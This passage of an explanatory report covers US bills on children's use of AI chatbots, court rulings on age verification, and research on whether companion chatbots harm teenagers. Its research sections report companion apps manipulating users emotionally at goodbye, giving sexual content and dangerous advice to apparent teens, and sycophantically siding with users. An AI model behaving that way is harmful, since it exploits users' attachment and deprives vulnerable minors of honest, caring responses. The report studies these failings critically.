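The Youth AI Privacy Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey, would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long chatbots can store what minors tell them. Cruz wanted parents to be able to extend that limit, for example for language learning, while Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought unlimited memory was too risky for children (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

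California regulated companion chatbots without waiting for Congress. Its law SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal users. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law doesn't ban minors from using companion chatbots or require age verification, but it lets people who are harmed sue.

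### What the courts have allowed

Supporters of age checks have one major legal victory, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law. The law requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults of proving their age was incidental. In August, Cruz cited the ruling in support of a federal bill on pornography sites.

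Age limits for social media have fared worse in court, because most of what teenagers see there is lawful for them to see. In 2025, federal judges permanently blocked laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for minors' accounts. In August, the Supreme Court declined to suspend a similar Mississippi law while the case continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November, an appeals court let Florida begin enforcing its ban on accounts for children under 14.

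The GUARD Act's offence for sexual content is close to what the Court approved in *Paxton*. Its ban on companions goes much further, since it also covers conversations that are usually not obscene, such as a teenager's chat with a fictional detective. In 2011, the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that minors have free speech rights of their own. A company challenging the companion ban would certainly rely on that case.

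The government's best answer would be that a chatbot's output may not be speech, a question Judge Conway left open in the Garcia case. Even if a court accepted that, what a teenager types to a chatbot is speech. The committee added a clause that would preserve the rest of the Act if a court struck down one part, so the criminal offences could remain in force without the ban.

### Do age checks keep teenagers out?

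Australia has run the largest test. Since 10 December 2025, big social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The government announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. According to Techdirt's *protect the children*, a collection of blog posts hostile to such bans, most children have found ways around the ban. Both claims can be true because the government counted accounts, and a child can have several or open a new one with a false age after a removal. France's Constitutional Council blocked a ban for under-15s in August 2026, before anyone could learn much from it.

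The closest thing to a trial of keeping minors off companion chatbots is the limits companies have set themselves. On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It first capped these chats at two hours a day, then removed them by 25 November. It kept other features for teenagers, such as making stories with characters, and sorted users by age with its own model and an outside verification service.

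Character.AI, the company that best fits the bill's definition, has already adopted a version of the ban. The bill would make the ban binding and extend it to competitors, which matters because a teenager who loses one companion app would naturally try another. Character.AI's removal of the chats cannot show how many teenagers switched, and the US Attorney General would find it harder to enforce the law against a small app based abroad.

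In January 2026, OpenAI began using the age prediction system it had announced on the day of the hearing. The system uses signals such as the age of the account, the user's stated age and the times of day the user is active. Adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version can restore full access with a selfie or an identity document.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults, which would give them the adult version of the chatbot. OpenAI could catch more minors by applying the under-18 version whenever there is slight doubt, but it would then misjudge more adults and ask more of them for a selfie or identification. Better prediction would reduce both errors, though 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds use chatbots in similar ways and are hard to tell apart.

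Age prediction alone would probably not satisfy the GUARD Act. The bill requires an age check when a user creates a companion account, and a system that predicts age from behaviour has little data at that point. Companies would need some form of proof of age at sign-up, even if they later used prediction to find minors who had passed the first check.

### Privacy, speech and parents' choices

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the GUARD Act. EFF acknowledges that the committee narrowed the bill, which originally would have required age checks for nearly every AI chatbot. It still objects mainly because the checks would link people's chatbot use to their real identities. People tell companion chatbots things they tell nobody else, so a leak that connected names to conversations would be unusually damaging. Millions of Americans also have no current government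 ID or account at a major bank, and others may stop using a service rather than hand over documents.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, has long made a related argument against age verification in general. It argues that every adult who wants to use a service must also go through a check meant for children, and that some adults will stay away from lawful speech as a result.

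The bill partly addresses the privacy concerns about age checks. Companies could collect only the data they need to check a user's age or comply with the Act. They would have to encrypt it when sending it, delete it when they no longer need it, and never sell or share it. Users could also verify their age through an app store account instead of showing the chatbot company a document. But these rules don't help people without identification, and a company that breaks them will usually be caught only after a leak.

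EFF also worries that a customer service bot that responds kindly to an angry customer could count as a companion. That seems unlikely for most of these bots, because the bill excludes bots that give limited replies and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. The worry is more reasonable for general-purpose chatbots. EFF also says state officials could enforce the $250,000 fines, but the bill only lets states seek court orders.

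The disagreement over whether parents should decide is harder to settle. EFF gives the example of a family that finds a chatbot useful for an isolated teenager who wants to practise social interaction. The GUARD Act would bar the teenager from using it even if the parents approved. Hawley has called for "bright-line rules", and the testimony at the hearing suggests why he would reject a parental exception. Doe and the Raines were attentive parents, but they did not know what the chatbots were doing, so their consent would have meant little.

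EFF also dislikes the parental approach. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) calls it a one-size-fits-all mandate for how teenagers get access to AI. The libertarian Reason Foundation warns in *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* that adults would have to prove they are not minors. The bill as introduced expressly does not require such proof, but a company can be liable for missing what the circumstances made obvious, and the safest way to avoid liability is to check everyone's age.

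The GUARD Act is the easier of the two bills to justify for products like Character.AI, which sell a relationship with the chatbot. For ChatGPT, a ban that depends on what a user confides looks unworkable without checking every user's age. Alerts to parents seem more proportionate, though neither measure helps a teenager whose problems come from their parents.

### Where the bills stand

At the hearing, Blumenthal suggested adding chatbots to KOSA or dealing with them separately. Congress has tried both. On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, 267 to 117. It combines a weaker version of KOSA with other measures, including parental controls for AI chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explains that platforms would need "reasonable policies" against certain harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, but would have no duty of care.

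On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee separately approved by voice vote KOSA with the duty of care, the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys. KOSA had 75 co-sponsors by then, but the House and Senate still had to settle their differences, as Hagen (2026) notes in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

Preemption is one of the biggest disputes. Cantwell said that the House bill's language would have prevented the social media cases in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the House compromise, replied that the bill explicitly lets states pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. The two claims may not conflict, because a clause can let states pass stricter statutes and still give a company an argument against an ordinary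 negligence suit.

In June, the White House offered to support KOSA and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Child safety advocates would give up a lot in that trade. By contrast, the GUARD Act leaves in place any state law that is at least as protective, and the CHATBOT Act overrides only state laws that conflict with it.

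States have meanwhile become the main source of chatbot rules. They had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a think tank report that opposes copying social media rules. Technology companies are trying to shape those bills to exempt some of their key products, as McQue (2026) found in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*.

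By October, lawmakers had still not agreed on which online safety measures to combine, and Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was also pressing for a minimum age for social media (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). Supporters then looked to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. But the online safety measure in the Senate's mid-November version was a different Hawley and Durbin bill, which would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

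The two senators also introduced a bill on 16 November to stop companies from using advance arbitration agreements in cases where a minor was harmed online. The bill seems to cover a case like Jane Doe's and would avoid the doubt about arbitration under the AI LEAD Act.

Like the AI LEAD Act, these bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 if they have not passed. The GUARD Act would then need another committee vote, without Durbin, who is retiring from the Senate that month.

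## Do companion chatbots harm teenagers in the way social media is said to?

Researchers have not shown that companion chatbots harm teenagers in general, and most long-term studies of chatbots cover adults. The evidence on social media is better and points to small average harms, which specialists still dispute. Any harm from chatbots would also arise differently, because a social media feed exposes a teenager to other people, while a companion chatbot takes their place.

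### How strong is the case against social media?

At the hearing, witnesses treated the harm from social media as settled, but it isn't.

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in the US and Britain. Researchers can measure technology use and well-being in thousands of defensible ways, so Orben and Przybylski tried a great many instead of picking one. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in well-being, which is a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected that the analysis combined social media with television and gaming, and girls with boys. They found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for girls and social media alone. Neither side could tell from these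 surveys whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers used it more.

The spread of Facebook through American colleges gives better evidence on cause, because it opened to one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' health surveys before and after Facebook arrived with surveys from colleges that didn't have it yet. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Their evidence suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The result can't show how infinite scroll affects 13-year-olds, because the study covered college students, and early Facebook had no like button and, for most of that period, no news feed.

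Other economists have paid people to stop using social media. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020) found that four weeks off Facebook improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. A later experiment by Allcott and a larger team, with about 35,000 users before the 2020 US election, found gains of 0.06 from leaving Facebook and 0.04 from leaving Instagram. The participants were adults, although the Instagram gain came mainly from women under 25. Someone who quits alone still has friends on the app, so these experiments may understate the benefit of a whole school leaving together.

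Newer studies follow the same children for years. Jason Nagata of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues tracked nearly 12,000 US children for three years from age 9 or 10, as Neuroscience News reported. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later. The researchers found no evidence that depression led children to use social media more, according to AJMC (2025). Neuroscience News' *Two Hours of Daily Social Media Linked to Teen Depression* describes a Melbourne study of almost 1,200 young people. Those who spent at least two hours a day on social media had a higher risk of depressive symptoms a year later, and the risk was greatest among girls aged 12 and 13. But a University of Manchester team followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no evidence that heavier use led to more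 anxiety or depression the next year.

Hours of use may be the wrong measure of harm. The Korean study *Associations of smartphone use duration and loneliness with depressive symptoms* notes that screen time alone has a limited link with adolescent mental health, while compulsive use has a stronger one.

*Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a review by the US National Academies, concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Haidt still argues that it is a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that the evidence mostly shows that troubled teenagers use these platforms more. Social media could also seriously harm a minority of teenagers even if its average effect is small, and researchers disagree about how large that minority is.

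### How many teenagers use companion chatbots?

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported on a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72 per cent had used a companion chatbot at least once, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month, and 13 per cent used one daily. The Senate heard the 72 per cent figure loosely stated as "three in four".

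A third of respondents used these products for social interaction or relationships, including practising conversation, but Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72 per cent "use AI for companionship". Nine per cent of all respondents described a chatbot as a friend or best friend, and 8 per cent used one for romantic or flirtatious interactions. Even the 72 per cent may be too high. The survey counted ChatGPT when teenagers used it as a companion, and Robb later told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some had confused companionship with other uses.

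In Common Sense Media's survey, 80 per cent of users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6 per cent spent less. These figures don't support what the organisation's Steyer said when he announced the survey, when he spoke of a generation replacing human connection with machines.

Gallup's survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries also found that about a third (33 per cent) had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). Those who had were lonelier, but about 93 per cent of all respondents had a strong in-person friendship. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

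Younger children show a similar pattern. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 54 per cent of daily AI users aged 9 to 17 felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used AI less than monthly or never. The survey covered every kind of AI, including search summaries, so it is weak evidence about companion chatbots.

### What have tests and experiments found?

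Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab tested companion apps while posing as teenagers. Character.AI, Nomi and Replika readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice, and Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. In November 2025, the two groups reported that the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often responded well to a single explicit statement of distress but missed warning signs spread across a long conversation.

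Tests like these show that a safeguard can fail, but they can't show how often it fails for ordinary teenagers, because the testers were looking for failures. The results also go out of date quickly. Character.AI, for example, has since ended open-ended chats for minors.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Five of the six apps they audited used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, hints that the user was about to miss something, or role-played physical restraint, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In experiments with adults, these replies kept people chatting longer. This is the best evidence so far that some companion apps keep users chatting in ways they would probably not choose. But chatting longer is not in itself harmful, and the experiments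 did not measure harm to mental health.

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known randomised trial in 2025. They had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, which was the most widely reported result. However, the trial didn't randomise how much people used ChatGPT, so this result is a correlation. Everyone also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared over the four weeks without one.

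Two smaller experiments did include a comparison without AI, and both give some reason to doubt that chatbots are inherently addictive. One assigned 183 people to either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games were more habit-forming. In the other, described in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, about 50 people felt no more dependent on AI after regular friendly chats than after keeping a journal. Neither experiment was large enough to detect harm to a small minority.

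### What happens to users over time?

Longitudinal studies of adolescents who rely on chatbots for companionship are still mostly missing, as they were when Keesing and Sunderland (2025) pointed out the gap in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* the day before the hearing.

The closest study of Character.AI, the main product, is about adults. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users tended to remain heavy users, and continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Spending less time with people in person statistically accounted for most of that link, which fits the idea that chatbots displace friends. But the team measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as well-being, so people whose friendships had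 faded for other reasons could have produced the same result. The indirect effects were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and 63 per cent of the original sample had dropped out.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They report that more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, but only when they measured loneliness with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. They urge caution about both results.

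*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes one longitudinal study of adolescents, from China. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health. Nagata found the opposite order for social media. That study measured time spent, while the Chinese study measured dependence and was not specifically about companion apps. Still, anyone who says that chatbots are repeating the harm of social media has to account for the Chinese result. Present evidence better supports the view that troubled teenagers seek out AI than the view that AI causes their troubles, though a chatbot could still make things worse for a teenager who is already in distress.

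### What can a chat log show?

The families' cases rest on a different kind of evidence, the chat logs. A log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but it can be enough to identify a dangerous design without a population study, for example if the chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, or if a user disclosed a plan to self-harm and the chatbot continued the conversation as before.

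Logs from lawsuits can't show how common such conversations are or how they usually end, because families go to court after the worst outcomes. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people. Some of them would have come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped others. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow young users over time and record their chatbot use, suicidal thoughts and treatment, as *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes. The companies could help by sharing a representative sample of conversations, with privacy protections, rather than only those that courts order them to produce.

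### Feeds and companions compared

Social media feeds and chatbots both adapt to what people like. A feed ranks posts by how likely a user is to watch or respond to them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This is one source of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and endorse what they already think.

After that, the suspected harms differ. Instagram shows a teenager other people's looks, parties and like counts, so the main concerns are unfavourable comparison and bullying. A private chat has no peers to envy and no audience. The danger there is too little disagreement. A friend might tell a teenager that they are wrong about a quarrel, or that they need help, while a sycophantic chatbot takes their side. Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made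 people surer that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict.

Another difference from social media is that companion chatbots express affection themselves, while even shallow likes come from other people. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 young people aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot conversation about being ignored in a school project. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but made clear that AI has no feelings. Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67 per cent chose the warmer chatbot and 14 per cent the plainer one. Those who preferred the warmer one had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one, so the warmer style may appeal most to the teenagers who could be harmed most by relying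 on it. However, the participants only read transcripts, and the study did not measure the effects of months of such conversations.

Memory could strengthen a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. The chatbot can bring up secrets the teenager shared earlier, and switching to another app means losing that history. This effect is plausible, but the experiments above did not test memory separately from the rest of the design.

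Both products can also take time away from friends. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes researchers' concern that adolescents who take difficult conversations to AI miss the chance to learn how to have them with people. Teenagers on social media can at least talk to friends, who may also notice a worrying post and tell an adult. A private chat with a chatbot includes no other person who could do this.

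### The benefits

Some teenagers say companions help them. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39 per cent of users said they had applied social skills practised with a companion in real life, most often starting conversations. In other research, a small proportion of users credited a companion with preventing a suicide attempt. These self-reports do not prove that companions are safe. But the accounts of harm are the same kind of evidence, so it would be inconsistent to accept only the reports of benefit or only the reports of harm.

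Whether chatbots harm teenagers also depends on whom they could turn to instead. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* reports that 40 per cent of US adolescents with a recent major depressive episode received no mental health care, and these adolescents may have nobody to turn to but a chatbot.

The effect of chatbots on well-being seems to depend on what people use them for. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that heavier use of Character.AI was associated with higher well-being in general, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. That would favour restricting simulated relationships rather than chatbots as a whole.

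### Are lawmakers reusing a failed approach?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published the most direct criticism of the comparison in August 2026. Ambrose argues in the report that social media and chatbots are "vastly different" and that legislators are reusing age checks, content restrictions and bans that did not work the first time. She rejects the word "addiction" as medically inaccurate. She also rejects the comparison with tobacco, arguing that every cigarette contains the same dangerous chemicals while chatbots vary, and that research has not shown chatbots to cause harm on that scale.

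ITIF calls itself independent and nonpartisan. Its corporate supporters have included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all offer AI chatbots and would bear some of the cost of stricter rules. Ambrose's report does not name its funders. These ties are a reason to check her argument but not to dismiss it, and the evidence above supports her on tobacco. She also accepts that chatbots need procedures for suicidal children, and wants parental controls to deal with companions that act "sad" when a user misses a day.

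Her case is weakest on sycophancy. She says the worry has as little merit as earlier complaints about algorithms, and cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic AI even when it gave bad advice. But in the same study, sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a conflict. People can prefer something that is bad for them. Allcott's participants wanted substantial payment to give up Facebook, yet felt slightly better without it. And if the two products really are vastly different, weak evidence that social media causes harm doesn't justify dismissing concerns about chatbots.

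The best reply to ITIF is that the old rules do fit badly, so new ones are needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, agrees in *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* that the approach used for social media is insufficient. It wants chatbots to drop the human-like persona by default for minors. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) similarly argues that regulation must cover missing guardrails, damage to social development, and designs that create emotional dependence.

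Kim's experiment suggests that a plainer default need not make chatbots much less useful, since the young people's helpfulness ratings for the two versions did not differ significantly. It also raises a problem for ITIF's preference for leaving such settings to parents, because more than half of the parents who expressed a view preferred the warmer chatbot too.
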